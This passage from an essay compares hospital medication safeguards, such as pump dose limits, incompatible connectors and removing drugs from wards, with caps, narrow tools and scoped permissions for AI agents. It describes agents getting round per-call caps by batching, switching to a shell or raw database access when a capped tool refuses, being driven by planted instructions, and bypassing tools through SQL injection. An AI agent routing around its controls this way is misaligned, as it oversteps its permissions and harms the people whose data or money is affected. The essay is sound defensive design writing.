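Alamer and Alanazi's review includes more favourable results. In one before-and-after study, infusion errors fell by almost 80% when staff used the library but did not fall significantly when they didn't. The review also describes a controlled trial by Rothschild and colleagues in critically ill patients, which found no significant reduction in harm from drugs. Nurses could easily bypass the library and often overrode alerts, which may explain the result.

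Dose limits probably do stop a small number of very large overdoses. The evidence that they reduce ordinary infusion errors is much weaker.

### Choosing the numbers

Kuitunen and colleagues set each soft limit for the Helsinki unit at 1.1 times the highest usual dose, which leaves doctors room to round doses. They set no hard limits, because intensive care patients occasionally need more than the usual maximum. At Cincinnati, 60% of the library's drugs and fluids had a hard maximum.

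A single hard limit can block deliberate high doses as well as mistakes. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) describes pump records from Bogotá, where the hard limit for noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, was 0.8 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The blocked attempts ranged from 0.9 to 280. The lowest could have been a doctor's deliberate choice for a very sick patient, while the highest, at 350 times the limit, was almost certainly a slip. With a soft limit near 0.8 and a much higher hard limit, staff could confirm the lower dose, and the pump would still block the higher one.

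Pharmacists can also adjust limits after reading the logs. Alamer and Alanazi describe a hospital that raised its soft limit for heparin, which prevents blood clots, from 1,500 to 1,800 units per hour and cut the related overrides by about 55%. But raising a limit always reduces overrides, so the hospital would still need to check that doses between the old and new limits were safe.

Limits only work if the library is complete and up to date. In the English study, the library had no suitable entry for a third of the infusions on smart pumps. Cincinnati's nurses used basic mode for 13% of infusion starts, partly because the library lacked many of the fluids they needed. AHRQ PSNet's *Intravenous smart pump drug library compliance*, on 44 US hospitals, reports that staff used the library more where it had more profiles. New limits can also arrive late. Alamer and Alanazi cite a study in which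 11 of 12 health systems took 22 to 192 days to get updates onto their pumps.

### From doses to refunds and rows

A cap on an agent works the same way. The software compares a number in the tool call, or a count of what the call would affect, with a stored maximum. Caps are good at catching errors like the deletion in the previous section, where an agent meant to remove 12 test accounts and selected 48,000. With a maximum of 100 rows, the software would refuse the command even if nobody had recorded that 12 was the right number.

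Agents can make errors similar to a slipped decimal point. Many payment services take amounts in cents, so an agent that mixes up the units can refund $4,500 instead of $45. A $500 cap stops this mistake, but stopping the opposite one, a refund of 45 cents, requires a minimum as well. Pumps also have minimums, and these minimums produced about a third of the alerts in Cincinnati.

The values below are illustrative, for an agent that handles customer service.

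| What the cap counts | Limit on one call | Limit over time | An error that still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money refunded | $500 | $2,000 a day | A $40 refund to the wrong customer |
| Database rows changed | 100 | 300 per task | The wrong 12 accounts |
| Files deleted | 20 | 50 per task | The only copy of a contract |
| Message recipients | 5 | 200 a day | A private document sent to one outsider |
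| Tool calls | Not applicable | 30 a minute | One harmful call |

The last column shows the agent's equivalent of the wrong drug at a plausible dose. The comparison with pumps is weakest here. A higher dose of a given drug is usually more dangerous to a given patient, so dose is a reasonable measure of risk, but the number of files deleted is a much less reliable measure of the damage.

### Where to enforce a cap

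A cap written into the prompt is only a warning, and a cap that the model supplies as an argument, such as "max_rows: 100", has the same weakness as "confirm: true". Like a ban on deleting records, a cap is usually safest when enforced by the service that receives the call, or through the account the agent uses there. The agent's credentials must not allow it to raise its own limit.

Some cloud services already offer numeric caps. Google's BigQuery, a database service for large datasets, lets users set a maximum number of bytes for one query. The service estimates the query's size before running it, and rejects it without charge if the estimate is over the limit. Administrators can add daily quotas for a project or a user. Amazon's Simple Email Service limits emails per day and per second. It counts recipients instead of messages, so an agent can't avoid the quota by sending one email to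 a long list.

Other limits protect less than their names suggest. An ordinary Google Cloud budget is a soft limit, because it sends alerts as spending rises but doesn't stop the spending. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has settings that cap the number of turns and the cost of an unattended run. These settings limit the bill for using the model but not what the agent does with its tools, since deleting a database can take one turn and cost a few cents.

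### Why a cap on each call isn't enough

An agent whose deletion fails with the message "maximum 100 rows" may split the job into 480 deletions of 100 rows. It needs no bad intention, because programmers normally handle size limits by working in batches. Every call then passes, and the agent deletes all 48,000 accounts.

The most an agent can spend before somebody stops it is the cap per call times the calls per minute times the minutes that pass. At $500 a refund and 10 refunds a minute, an agent stuck in a loop could pay out $500 × 10 × 60 = $300,000 in an hour. A daily cap of $2,000 would stop it after four refunds.

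Pumps combine limits for a similar reason. A nurse who raises the baby's fentanyl by 40% at a time never triggers a 50% rate-change limit, but three increases take the dose from 1 to 1.4, 1.96 and then 2.74, which triggers the soft limit of 2.2. Pumps that let patients give themselves painkillers commonly enforce a waiting time between doses, and many also cap the total over several hours.

If an agent has spent $1,900 of its $2,000 limit and makes two $100 payment calls at once, both may pass the check and bring the running total to $2,100. To prevent this, the software has to reserve the money in the same step as the check, before either payment goes out. It should also track the total by account or task, because an agent can reset a per-session total to zero by starting a new session or handing work to a second agent.

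### Soft and hard values from logged use

A company can start with its past refunds when setting a refund cap. Suppose 99% of its correct refunds were below $120 and the largest was $430. With Helsinki's multiplier, the soft limit would be 1.1 × $120 = $132. The hard limit could be $500, which is above every correct refund so far and is a loss the company can accept. If some correct refunds were larger than any loss the company could accept, no single hard limit could allow them all and still prevent unacceptable losses, so a person would have to approve those refunds.

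Someone should check the largest entries in the log before using them to set the limit, because an old mistake would push it up. The developer can then test the limits with the Helsinki researchers' method, replaying ordinary refunds with deliberate errors. A $45 refund hits the hard limit when multiplied by 100, exceeds the soft limit when multiplied by 10, and passes when doubled.

For an agent, the soft limit should pause the call and send it to a person for review, because a warning the model can dismiss is not an independent check. Even when a person reviews the calls, the pump data are a reason to keep these requests few and to look at individual cases before deciding that a limit is too tight.

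Different tasks need different caps, just as hospital care areas need different dose limits. A nightly job that archives old records may change thousands of rows, while an agent answering customers should change only a handful. One unusual job can also cause most of the alerts in a log. In one month at Cincinnati, a single patient accounted for 75% of all alerts. A developer who finds a similar cluster should give that job its own limit instead of raising the limit for every job. Developers can change a cap on a central server for every agent at once, whereas hospitals have to update thousands of pumps.

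### The agent's basic mode

For an agent, the equivalent of basic mode is any route to the same money or data that the cap doesn't cover, such as a second login, a tool that accepts raw database commands, or a general-purpose shell. If the capped refund tool rejects a request, the agent may switch to another tool that works.

Nurses often used basic mode because the library had no entry for what they needed. The remedy is to add the missing entry, and the same approach works for agents. If an agent keeps sending raw database commands to do a routine job, the developer can build a capped tool for that job and then remove the raw access. The logs should record whether the agent used the capped tool or raw access, as well as the amount. Otherwise, if refusals fall, the developer can't tell whether the agent is making fewer errors or has stopped using the capped tool.

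No published data on agents seem comparable to the pump logs. Companies document how their caps work, but not how often agents hit them, how often people raise them afterwards or how much damage they prevent. It is also unclear how often agents get the size of an action wrong, which a cap can catch, compared with how often they choose the wrong target, which it can't.

Caps on agents may have to withstand deliberate attacks, which pumps rarely face. An attacker who has planted instructions for an agent can request many refunds just below the cap. A daily limit on total refunds restricts the loss, but once the attacker reaches it, it also blocks all genuine refunds until the next day.

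## Incompatible connectors and tools that cannot express the wrong action

A dose limit checks how fast a pump delivers a drug, but not which tube the drug goes into. For decades, the drug could go into almost any tube, because manufacturers used the same joint, the Luer connector, on syringes, IV lines, spinal needles, feeding tubes and some blood pressure cuffs. *Critical Study on the Tube-to-Chip Luer Slip Connectors* describes the basic design, in which a tapered male part slides into a tapered female part and friction holds them together. Any male Luer part can therefore fit any female one, whatever is at the other end of the tube.

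FDA's *Examples of Medical Device Misconnections* describes several deaths from such errors. An epidural set delivers drugs to the space just outside the membrane around the spinal cord. An anaesthetist and a midwife connected one to a patient's IV tubing, and the patient died. Another patient died after somebody attached a feeding tube to a port on a ventilator's suction catheter and liquid feed ran into the lungs. In an emergency department, a woman came back from the bathroom and her spouse plugged the hose of her blood pressure cuff into her IV catheter. About 15 ml of air entered the vein and killed her. A hose that didn't fit the catheter would have stopped anyone from connecting it, including the spouse, whom staff training would not have reached.

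### A different shape for each use

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out to replace the universal joint with a family of standards called ISO 80369, whose first part appeared in 2010. FDA's *Reducing Risks through Standards Development for Medical Device Connectors* and ECRI list the parts, which include:

- Part 3, from July 2016, for feeding tubes. Manufacturers sell these connectors as ENFit.
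- Part 5, from March 2016, for blood pressure and tourniquet cuffs.
- Part 6, also from March 2016, for spinal, epidural and nerve-block equipment. These connectors go by the name NRFit.
- Part 7, for veins, arteries and injections, which keeps the Luer connector.

Hospitals could therefore leave their IV equipment as it was, provided that everything else stopped fitting it.

An NRFit connector is narrower and longer than a Luer connector, according to *Addressing human factors in the recognition and management of local anaesthetic systemic toxicity*. A Luer syringe tip is too wide for an NRFit socket, and an NRFit tip should be too thin for friction to hold it in a Luer socket. If a nurse fills a Luer syringe with a drug meant for a vein and then picks up the spinal line by mistake, the two parts won't join, even if the nurse hasn't noticed the error.

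The case for these connector shapes rests on geometry, bench tests and case reports. ISO 80369 includes methods for testing connectors and for assessing whether a design could connect to the wrong device. But nobody seems to have run a trial comparing wards that kept Luer connectors with wards that didn't, and such a trial would need a huge number of patients because the errors are rare.

The case reports do show that the hazard is real. In *Neuraxial and peripheral misconnection events leading to wrong-route medication errors* (2021), Viscusi, Hugo and colleagues reviewed published cases in which mix-ups involving spinal or nerve lines sent drugs to the wrong place. Two of the four researchers worked for Becton Dickinson, which makes medical devices. *Local anesthetic overdose during nurse-led epidural analgesia due to occlusion alarm misinterpretation* puts the review's total at 130 cases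 between 1999 and 2019. In 38, an IV drug went into the epidural space, and in 36, an epidural drug went into a vein. The review's abstract, reprinted in IVTEAM's *Misconnection events leading to wrong route medication errors*, lists 26 deaths, 16 of them from chemotherapy.

It is harder to show that the new connectors have reduced these errors. ECRI's *Survey results reveal tubing misconnections are common and underreported* cites a 2010 review that found 116 feeding tube misconnections and 21 deaths (18%). *The lingering safety menace* (2024) found 96 new cases reported from 2011 to 2023, with deaths in 4% and harm to a further 69% of patients who survived. These figures do not establish that ENFit caused the fall in deaths, because ENFit arrived partway through the second period, the two reviews may have counted different kinds of case, both include only reported errors, and neither shows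 how many feeding tubes staff connected correctly.

Changing the shape also made small doses harder to measure. Simmons and Hancock (2016), in *GEDSA Update April 2016*, described difficulties in measuring doses below 2 ml accurately with ENFit syringes, and a special low-dose tip as the solution. Babies often need doses this small, so a connector meant to prevent misconnections could have caused dosing errors. Some people who use feeding tubes at home also complained about the change. KFF Health News' *Promising Greater Safety, A Tiny Widget Creates Chaos For Tube Feeders* quotes a device designer who thought ENFit missed the cause of misconnections altogether, while the suppliers' association pointed to the United Kingdom, where it knew of no reported misconnections with ENFit.

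### Vincristine and the minibag

The strongest evidence for a physical barrier comes from vincristine, a cancer drug that should be given only into a vein. Some patients who receive it also need another drug, such as methotrexate, injected into the spinal fluid. When both drugs come in syringes, a doctor can pick up the wrong one and inject vincristine into the spinal fluid. The Joint Commission (2023) describes this error as nearly always fatal, causing a painful, irreversible paralysis that spreads up the body.

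The first published death from intrathecal vincristine dates from 1968. *Inadvertent intrathecal vincristine administration causes fatalities* counts 17 US cases and 49 elsewhere in the literature up to 2007. The ASCO Post's *NCCN Launches Campaign to Eradicate Fatal Vincristine Errors*, about a 2016 campaign, puts the deaths at 125. ISMP later gave a figure of more than 140, so published reports evidently miss many cases.

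Warnings did not end accidental injections of vincristine into the spine. The FDA strengthened the drug's label twice, according to a notice reproduced in *FDA Updates Vinca Alkaloid Labeling for Preparation in Intravenous Infusion Bags Only*, from the Florida cancer society FLASCO. The pharmacy's supply carried an explicit warning that the drug kills if it enters the spine, but staff who drew it into a syringe didn't always put the warning on the syringe. The drug's tall-man name, vinCRIStine, helps to distinguish it from vinBLAStine but doesn't affect where it is injected. *The quest to eliminate intrathecal vincristine errors* (Noble and Donaldson, 2010) called the error a classic systems failure that had resisted solution for nearly 40 years.

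The remedy was to stop putting vincristine in syringes. Pharmacists instead dilute it in a minibag, a small infusion bag holding about 25 ml for a child or 50 ml for an adult. That is too much fluid to inject into the spine, and a hanging bag with tubing looks nothing like a syringe of methotrexate. According to the Joint Commission, the change took a long time in the United States.

| Year | Step |
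|---|---|
| 2001 | ISMP's president and colleagues recommend diluting the drug |
| 2005 | The Joint Commission recommends dilution, preferably in a minibag |
| 2014 | ISMP includes minibags in its first list of best practices for hospitals |
| 2016 | A network of leading cancer centres starts its "Just Bag It" campaign |
| 2020 | The FDA removes syringes from the prescribing instructions |
| 2021 | 94% of hospitals in an ISMP survey report full compliance |

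In 2012, more than a decade after the first recommendation, only about half of US oncology sites reported diluting the drug in a minibag or waiting for confirmation that the spinal treatment was over. Centres in other countries also kept using syringes. In a survey sent to cancer pharmacists in 42 countries and published in 2015, 77.4% of centres used minibags and 31.1% used syringes, so some used both. The most common reasons for keeping syringes were speed and a fear that a slower infusion would leak into the tissue around the vein, although such leaks were very rare.

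ISMP knows of no wrong-route case with a minibag. Reporting is voluntary, and nobody has counted how many doses have been given by minibag. Still, the contrast with more than 140 deaths from wrong-route syringe injections is hard to dismiss, especially now that most American hospitals use bags, and the mechanism is easy to understand.

A minibag is still a weaker barrier than an incompatible connector, because its tubing could in principle connect to a spinal needle with a Luer fitting. A doctor would have to set up an obviously strange procedure to do this. Robert Carlson, who led the 2016 campaign, told reporters that an IV bag cannot be used for a spinal injection, while the Joint Commission more cautiously calls it mechanically difficult.

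### How the old connectors survive

Incompatible connectors protect patients only where hospitals have stopped using the old parts. Britain's safety agency told hospitals to use non-Luer devices for spinal injections by April 2011, as Clinical Services Journal's *Initiative will reduce wrong route errors* reported at the time. NRFit devices became available from 2017. But NHS England's *Transition to NRFit connectors for intrathecal and epidural procedures* (2024) found that many organisations had not switched completely, and attributed this to supply problems and an incomplete product range. The alert mentions recent incidents in which patients received a muscle relaxant, oxytocin and phenylephrine through epidural lines. It gave hospitals until 31 January 2025 to complete the switch.

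On the day of that deadline, an update to NHS England's *National Patient Safety Alert* allowed hospitals to declare compliance while keeping Luer devices for some procedures, if no suitable NRFit product existed or a professional body had judged the product unsuitable. Hospitals must list each exception as a risk and review it every year. This is sensible, since a missing part could delay an operation, but it leaves both connector shapes in the same hospital. An adapter with one shape at each end would also restore the dangerous connection.

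According to ECRI's *Take action to prevent tubing misconnections*, staff do not use ENFit syringes consistently, even in hospitals committed to stocking them, because the syringes aren't always available. When they aren't, nurses use whatever is available instead.

Some staff take the wrong syringe even when the right one is within reach. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025) asked 86 pairs of staff to give a mannequin 3 mg of morphine by mouth in a mock patient room at Lausanne University Hospital. Violet syringes were for oral use and transparent ones for injection. Only 56 pairs (65%) used a violet syringe, and six pairs (7%) injected the morphine under the skin. At least 24 pairs therefore gave the drug by mouth from an injection syringe. Doing so was harmless in itself, but it removed any protection the oral syringe could have offered.

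Nurses and healthcare assistants did much better than doctors, choosing the violet syringe in 77% of pairs compared with 33%. The cabinet also lacked the prescribed bottle and held injectable morphine and a weaker oral solution instead, which made mistakes more likely. These percentages don't estimate how often such errors happen on a ward. The exercise tested colour coding rather than incompatible tips, but those tips also work only if staff pick up the right syringe.

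### Leaving the wrong action out of a tool

A tool's arguments can restrict what an agent does, much as a connector's shape restricts what it can attach to. The developer decides which arguments the tool accepts, and if no combination of them describes a harmful action, the agent can't request one through that tool.

A fixed list, which programmers call an enum, limits an argument to a few named values. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (September 2025) gives a harmless example in which the agent can ask only for a "concise" or a "detailed" response. For a shipping tool, the list might be "standard" and "express", so that the agent can't invent a delivery method. A list prevents harmful choices only if all its values are safe. If an argument selects the "test" or "live" database, a fixed list prevents misspellings, but an agent that has confused the two can still choose "live".

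Giving test and live systems separate tools is safer. A function called "reset_test_database" with no arguments always resets the test database, because that database's address is written into its code. If the agent has no matching function for the live database, it cannot call one by mistake.

An email tool can let an agent save drafts but not send them, so a person has to send each message. Likewise, a developer can write a few database commands in advance and let the agent fill in only values such as an order number.

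Software has to enforce these limits by checking each call and rejecting values outside the list. The agent can then correct the rejected call. Some model providers can also restrict the output as the model generates it, so that an invalid value never appears. This is closer to physical connectors that don't fit together.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) advises developers to "poka-yoke your tools" by changing a tool's arguments to make mistakes harder. Its example is an agent for fixing software problems whose tools accepted relative file paths, which describe where a file is in relation to the current folder. The path "settings/config.txt", for instance, means one file in the main project folder and a different file, or none, anywhere else. After the agent moved to another folder, it kept making mistakes with these paths. The developers changed the tool to require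 absolute paths, which start from the top of the file system and identify the same file from any folder, and they report that the model then used the tool "flawlessly".

This is a developer's account, without error counts or a published trial, and it doesn't show how long the improvement lasted or whether other models benefited. The explanation is still convincing, because the change removed the agent's need to keep track of its current folder. Anchoring code edits to quoted text instead of line numbers has a similar advantage. An absolute path can still point to the wrong file, but it refers to the same file whichever folder the agent is in.

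### Redesigning a database tool

Suppose the company with 12 test accounts among its customers gives its agent one database tool, "run_sql", which runs any command in SQL, the standard language for databases. The company's logs show that the agent uses the tool for three jobs: looking up orders, correcting delivery addresses and deleting test accounts. The developer replaces "run_sql" with three narrower tools.

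- "find_orders" takes a customer number and returns that customer's orders.
- "change_delivery_address" takes an order number and a new address, and changes nothing else.
- "delete_test_account" takes one account number. Its code contains a fixed command that deletes the account only if the database marks it as a test account.

The table compares the two designs, assuming that the agent has no other route to the database.

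| What the agent tries to do | With "run_sql" | With the three tools |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every account with no orders | Deletes 48,000 accounts | Has no way to ask |
| Delete the whole table of orders | Deletes it | Has no way to ask |
| Delete a real customer's account by number | Deletes it | The tool refuses |
| Delete the wrong test account | Deletes it | Deletes it |
| Change the address on the wrong order | Changes it | Changes it |
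| Count last month's late deliveries | Works | Has to wait for a new tool |

The redesign prevents the first three errors without relying on the model to follow a rule or a person to approve anything, but it doesn't prevent the next two. The last row shows the drawback, and if such requests are common, somebody will be tempted to bring "run_sql" back.

The deletion tool also depends on the mark that identifies test accounts. If another tool lets the agent add that mark to a real account, the agent can delete the account in two steps.

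A careless developer can also make a narrow tool unsafe by pasting the agent's text into the database command as the account number. If the agent supplies "17 OR true", the command deletes any account that meets the condition "is a test account and is numbered 17, or true". Every account meets that condition, so the tool deletes them all. Like an adapter between incompatible connectors, the text bypasses the tool's restriction. The tool should accept only a whole number and pass it to the database separately from the command, so that the database always treats it as a value.

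### The shell as a universal connector

Many agents also have a shell, or command line, which undoes the scheme much as a Luer port left on a spinal line would. If the agent's credentials give the shell access to the customer database, the agent can run the 48,000-row deletion there.

According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (April 2026), a shell passes the software around the model only a string of text, with "the same shape for every action". The software has to tell a command that reads a file from one that wipes a disk before it can block just one of them. A dedicated tool has a name and separate arguments, so the software can easily hold every call to it for approval or record what the agent asked for. Anthropic suggests dedicated tools especially for actions that are hard to reverse.

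The same article argues for keeping the shell. A developer can't foresee every job, and a model skilled with a shell can combine existing programs in ways nobody planned. In late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of the software problems in a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified with just a shell and a text editor, the best result at the time. When Anthropic let a later model, Opus 4.6, write code to filter the results of its own tools, its accuracy on a web research test rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. These figures measure completed tasks, not how many harmful commands the models ran.

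Narrow tools also have a drawback, since the model has to choose among them. In Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (April 2026), Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, describes the choice between one general tool and fifty specialised ones. Claude Code had about 20 tools at the time, and the team set a high bar for adding another because each tool gives the model one more option to consider. Anthropic had already warned in 2025 that too many tools, or overlapping ones, can distract an agent.

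Shihipar's examples support both sides. The team wanted Claude to ask users multiple-choice questions. It first added a list of questions to the tool Claude used to submit a plan, but asking for both at once confused the model. The team then told Claude to write the questions in a particular text format, but Claude added extra sentences, left out options or abandoned the format. A dedicated question tool worked better and also made the agent wait for an answer. But an early to-do list tool began to limit newer models. Claude treated the list as fixed when it should have changed its plan, so the team replaced the tool.

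That example is a reason to review tools that compensate for a model's weaknesses, but not a good reason to remove a barrier against a rare disaster, because a tool that prevents one deletion a year will look useless on most days. *Agent Harness Design* describes a mode in which a second Claude model judges whether each shell command is safe, which could reduce the need for dedicated tools. However, Anthropic recommends that mode only where users trust the general direction of the task, and still sees a place for dedicated tools in some high-stakes actions. The second model can misjudge a command, so it is more like a colleague checking the syringe than a connector that doesn't fit.

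A developer can give an agent both a shell and narrow tools. The shell runs in a closed-off environment with copies of the files the agent needs, and the narrow tools handle customer records, payments and email. The agent keeps most of the shell's flexibility for writing code and analysing data, and a bad command can damage only the copies. This works only if the closed-off environment has no route to the live systems.

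### The wrong value of the right kind

Connectors and typed arguments block inputs of the wrong kind, such as an IV syringe on a spinal line or an SQL condition where an account number belongs, but not a wrong value of the right kind. Tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, can cause severe seizures if a doctor mistakes it for a local anaesthetic and injects it into the spine. *Refractory Status Epilepticus Following Erroneous Intrathecal Injection of Tranexamic Acid* recommends NRFit connectors but warns that they may not prevent this, because the mistake happens when somebody picks up the wrong vial. The doctor then draws the drug into a spinal syringe, which fits the connector.

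Developers can help a tool catch some wrong values by giving each kind of identifier its own format. If customer numbers and order numbers are both plain digits, an agent can put one where the other belongs. If every customer number starts with "CUS-" and every order number with "ORD-", the tool can reject the swap. Clear names also help the model avoid the mistake, and Anthropic recommends calling an argument "user_id" instead of "user". It also found that Claude made fewer errors in retrieving information when tools replaced long random identifiers with meaningful names or simple numbers.

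A tool can also require two values that have to agree. For example, "change_delivery_address" could require both the order number and the customer number, and reject the call if the database shows that the order belongs to a different customer. This catches an agent that gets one of the two numbers wrong, but not one that chose the wrong customer at the start and then looked up that customer's order.

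Narrow tools also offer some protection against attackers. Instructions planted in an email can't make the agent call a function it doesn't have, but they could still get it to pass any value that its functions accept. For example, an attacker could use "change_delivery_address" to send a customer's parcel to any valid address.

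## Removing drugs from wards and narrowing an agent's permissions

Narrow tools limit what an agent can request, but the agent can bypass them if it finds another route to the same system. Taking away its access to the system closes all the routes. Hospitals did this when they removed concentrated potassium chloride from wards. Many patients need the drug in diluted form, but it can stop the heart if a nurse injects it undiluted into a vein.

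A standard British ampoule held 20 millimoles of potassium in 10 ml. Staff had to dilute it in a large bag of fluid and infuse it slowly, usually over hours. Health minister Lord Warner told the UK Parliament (2004) of reported cases of staff giving the concentrate instead of salt solution or water. Nurses use those two fluids all day to dissolve drugs and flush lines.

*Keep close tabs on your KCl* (1998), a trade newsletter article, estimated that potassium chloride caused five to ten deaths a year in the United States. That year the Joint Commission described ten such deaths. Eight of the patients had received the concentrate directly, and in six of those cases staff had mistaken it for another drug.

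Some hospitals had already removed concentrated potassium chloride from their wards. Brauer and Rendell-Baker (1990), in *Potassium, Epi Removed to Prevent Accidental Misuse*, describe a death at their own hospital, where someone injected potassium chloride instead of a diuretic. Afterwards, they could not think of any situation on the wards or in the operating rooms that would require the concentrate immediately. The hospital moved the vials to its pharmacy, which was open day and night and could supply a diluted solution.

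Britain's National Patient Safety Agency called for the same change nationwide in its first alert, on 23 July 2002. Hospitals had until 31 October to remove the concentrate from routine ward stock, according to the extract reprinted by ISMP Canada. BBC News reported that three people had died in a few NHS trusts over six months, and that hospitals had to use a diluted version instead. The Joint Commission adopted a similar goal for American hospitals, and Australia issued its own alert in 2003.

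The diluted version mattered because patients still needed potassium. Without it, staff would soon have found a way to get the ampoules back. A few areas still needed the concentrate, and Lord Warner gave heart bypass surgery as an example.

### What removal achieved

Lankshear, Sheldon and colleagues interviewed staff and inspected 207 clinical areas in 20 randomly selected NHS trusts to check whether British hospitals had complied (*Evaluation of the implementation of the alert*, 2005). They concluded that the alert had quickly led to local policies that made the concentrate less available. Of those interviewed, 78% of nurses but only 30% of junior doctors knew about the alert.

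The low figure of 30% matters much less here than it would for a warning, because a doctor who has never heard of the alert still can't pick up an ampoule that isn't on the ward. The researchers attributed the alert's success partly to the kind of change involved, and cautioned that later alerts might not work as well. Their study assessed policies and stock, so it can't show how many deaths the alert prevented.

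Nearly all American hospitals have also removed the concentrate from ordinary wards. In June 2021 ISMP reported the first death in 14 years from an accidental direct injection of it, according to Health Care Logistics' *Asking These Questions Can Save a Life!* This suggests that deaths have fallen sharply from the earlier rate of five to ten a year. But the earlier figure is a newsletter's estimate and the later one depends on voluntary reports, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

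The 2021 death happened during a resuscitation in intensive care. The hospital kept the concentrate only in its pharmacy, but a pharmacist asked for a vial, a colleague delivered it to the patient's room, and after several misunderstandings somebody injected it. AHRQ's *Administration of concentrated potassium chloride for injection during a code* (2021) summarises the advice that followed, which focuses on teamwork and communication. These are weaker safeguards than keeping the drug off the ward, but they are most of what is left when a hospital still needs the drug somewhere.

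### The vecuronium death at Vanderbilt

Wards can't send every dangerous drug back to the pharmacy. Almost all American hospitals keep ward stock in automated dispensing cabinets, computerised cupboards that hold dozens to hundreds of drugs. Normally, a nurse selects a patient and can take only the drugs a pharmacist has verified for that patient. For emergencies, an override lets the nurse search the cabinet's stock before a pharmacist has reviewed the order.

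On 26 December 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was waiting for a scan and asked for something to calm her. Her doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam, and a pharmacist verified the order. A nurse, RaDonda Vaught, went to get it.

ISMP's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*, from January 2019, reconstructs what happened next from a federal inspection report. Vaught typed "VE" under Murphey's name and found nothing, because the cabinet searched generic names by default and midazolam starts with "MI". She switched to the override, typed "VE" again and took the first drug on the list, vecuronium, which paralyses muscles, including those used for breathing.

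The sedative was probably already available under its generic name, since the pharmacist had verified the order about ten minutes earlier. Vaught therefore needed only a better search, but the override gave her access to far more drugs.

Vaught passed several warnings. The screen displayed a red box with a warning that the drug should have an urgent order, and the top of the vial was printed with "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". Vecuronium is also a powder, unlike Versed, which is a liquid. Vaught turned the vial over to read the mixing instructions but did not read the name on the front. ISMP's account mentions one on-screen warning, but court documents cited by Advisory Board (2022) refer to at least five that she bypassed at the cabinet.

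ECRI's *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* points out that radiology had no barcode scanner available to catch the mix-up. Vaught injected the drug and left for another task. A hospital porter found Murphey unresponsive 25 to 30 minutes later, and she died the next day after doctors withdrew life support. In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

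A central dispute was how unusual her override was. Vaught told the nursing board that Murphey's care alone had needed at least 20 overrides in three days and that nurses could not get a bag of fluids without one (Michigan Public, 2022). A former colleague testified that all Vanderbilt nurses had faced delays at the cabinets in late 2017, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*. But the hospital's medication safety officer testified that the technical problems with the cabinets had ended weeks before the error.

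If Vaught's account is right, nurses used the same procedure to get a bag of saline as to get a drug that stops a patient's breathing. Someone who dismisses warnings all day to get harmless items has little reason to expect the next one to be different.

### Longer searches and shorter override lists

ISMP's first recommendation after the death was to remove paralysing drugs from areas where staff don't routinely need them. In intensive care and emergency departments, which do need them, it recommended keeping the drugs in a sealed box or a kit for inserting a breathing tube, or at least in a cabinet pocket with a locked lid.

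ISMP also wants hospitals to allow overrides for only a few drugs. Paralysing drugs may have to stay on that list, because a patient who needs a breathing tube can't always wait for a pharmacist. For these drugs, ISMP suggests that a second person check the removal and that the nurse answer an on-screen question about whether the patient is on a ventilator. It concedes that some cabinets may not be able to withhold the drug whatever the nurse answers, so the question may be only a soft stop.

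The best-known recommendation is to make nurses type at least five letters of a drug's name. Three letters would have been enough to distinguish Versed from vecuronium, but KFF Health News' 2022 article *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* found seven later incidents in which staff had searched with three letters or fewer and then given, or nearly given, the wrong drug. In one, a nurse typed three letters and took the painkiller ketorolac instead of the anaesthetic ketamine, and the patient needed treatment for bleeding.

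One of the two main manufacturers, Omnicell, added a five-letter search but left it off by default. The other, BD, raised its minimum to three letters in 2019 and later let hospitals choose up to five. Longer searches are also more likely to fail when staff misspell a drug's name. Staff at one hospital chain typed "morfine", and a nurse in Atlanta spent almost 20 minutes looking for Solu-Medrol because she had left out the hyphen.

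Five letters aren't always enough either. ISMP's 2024 *Call to Action* cites a study that counted how many opening letters drug names share. Hydroxychloroquine, used for malaria and lupus, and the antihistamine hydroxyzine share their first seven. In hospitals' lists of high-alert drugs, the longest overlap was most often six letters. ISMP now wants cabinets to require more letters until only one name fits, and continues to recommend the five-letter minimum until manufacturers add this feature.

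### Four ways to narrow a permission

An agent's credentials are its equivalent of the cabinet. They are the passwords and tokens (long strings that a program sends with each request) that services accept as proof that a caller may act. A scoped permission is a credential that works only within set limits. Suppose an agent has to fix a login problem on a booking site's staging system, a copy of the live system where developers test changes. A developer could restrict the agent's credential in four ways.

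| Scope | What the agent's credential allows | A call that the service refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Reading logs and restarting programs | Deleting anything |
| Resource | The login program | Restarting the payment program |
| Environment | Staging | Restarting the live login program |
| Time | The next hour | Any request tomorrow |

Each restriction prevents some harm that the others allow. An agent whose credential works only in staging can still wipe staging, and an agent with read-only access to everything can still expose customers' records.

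The safest starting point is to deny by default, meaning the service refuses every request unless a rule allows it. A list of forbidden actions fails whenever the developer overlooks one. With deny-by-default, an oversight usually leads to a refused call, which somebody will notice and can correct. A cabinet in its normal mode works the same way and keeps a drug locked up until a pharmacist has verified it for the patient.

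Short-lived credentials limit the damage from tokens that people forget to delete. If a token expires after an hour, a copy in an old file is useless a week later. An agent can still misuse the token during that hour, so expiry can't replace the other restrictions.

A developer can also keep an access token out of the agent's reach. The agent sends its request without the token to a separate program called a proxy. The proxy checks the request against the rules, adds the token and forwards the request to the service. The agent receives the result but never the token, so it can't reuse the token in another tool or reveal it to an attacker. The proxy must check every request, because adding a token with broad permissions to unchecked requests would give the agent all of those permissions.

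### Nine seconds at PocketOS

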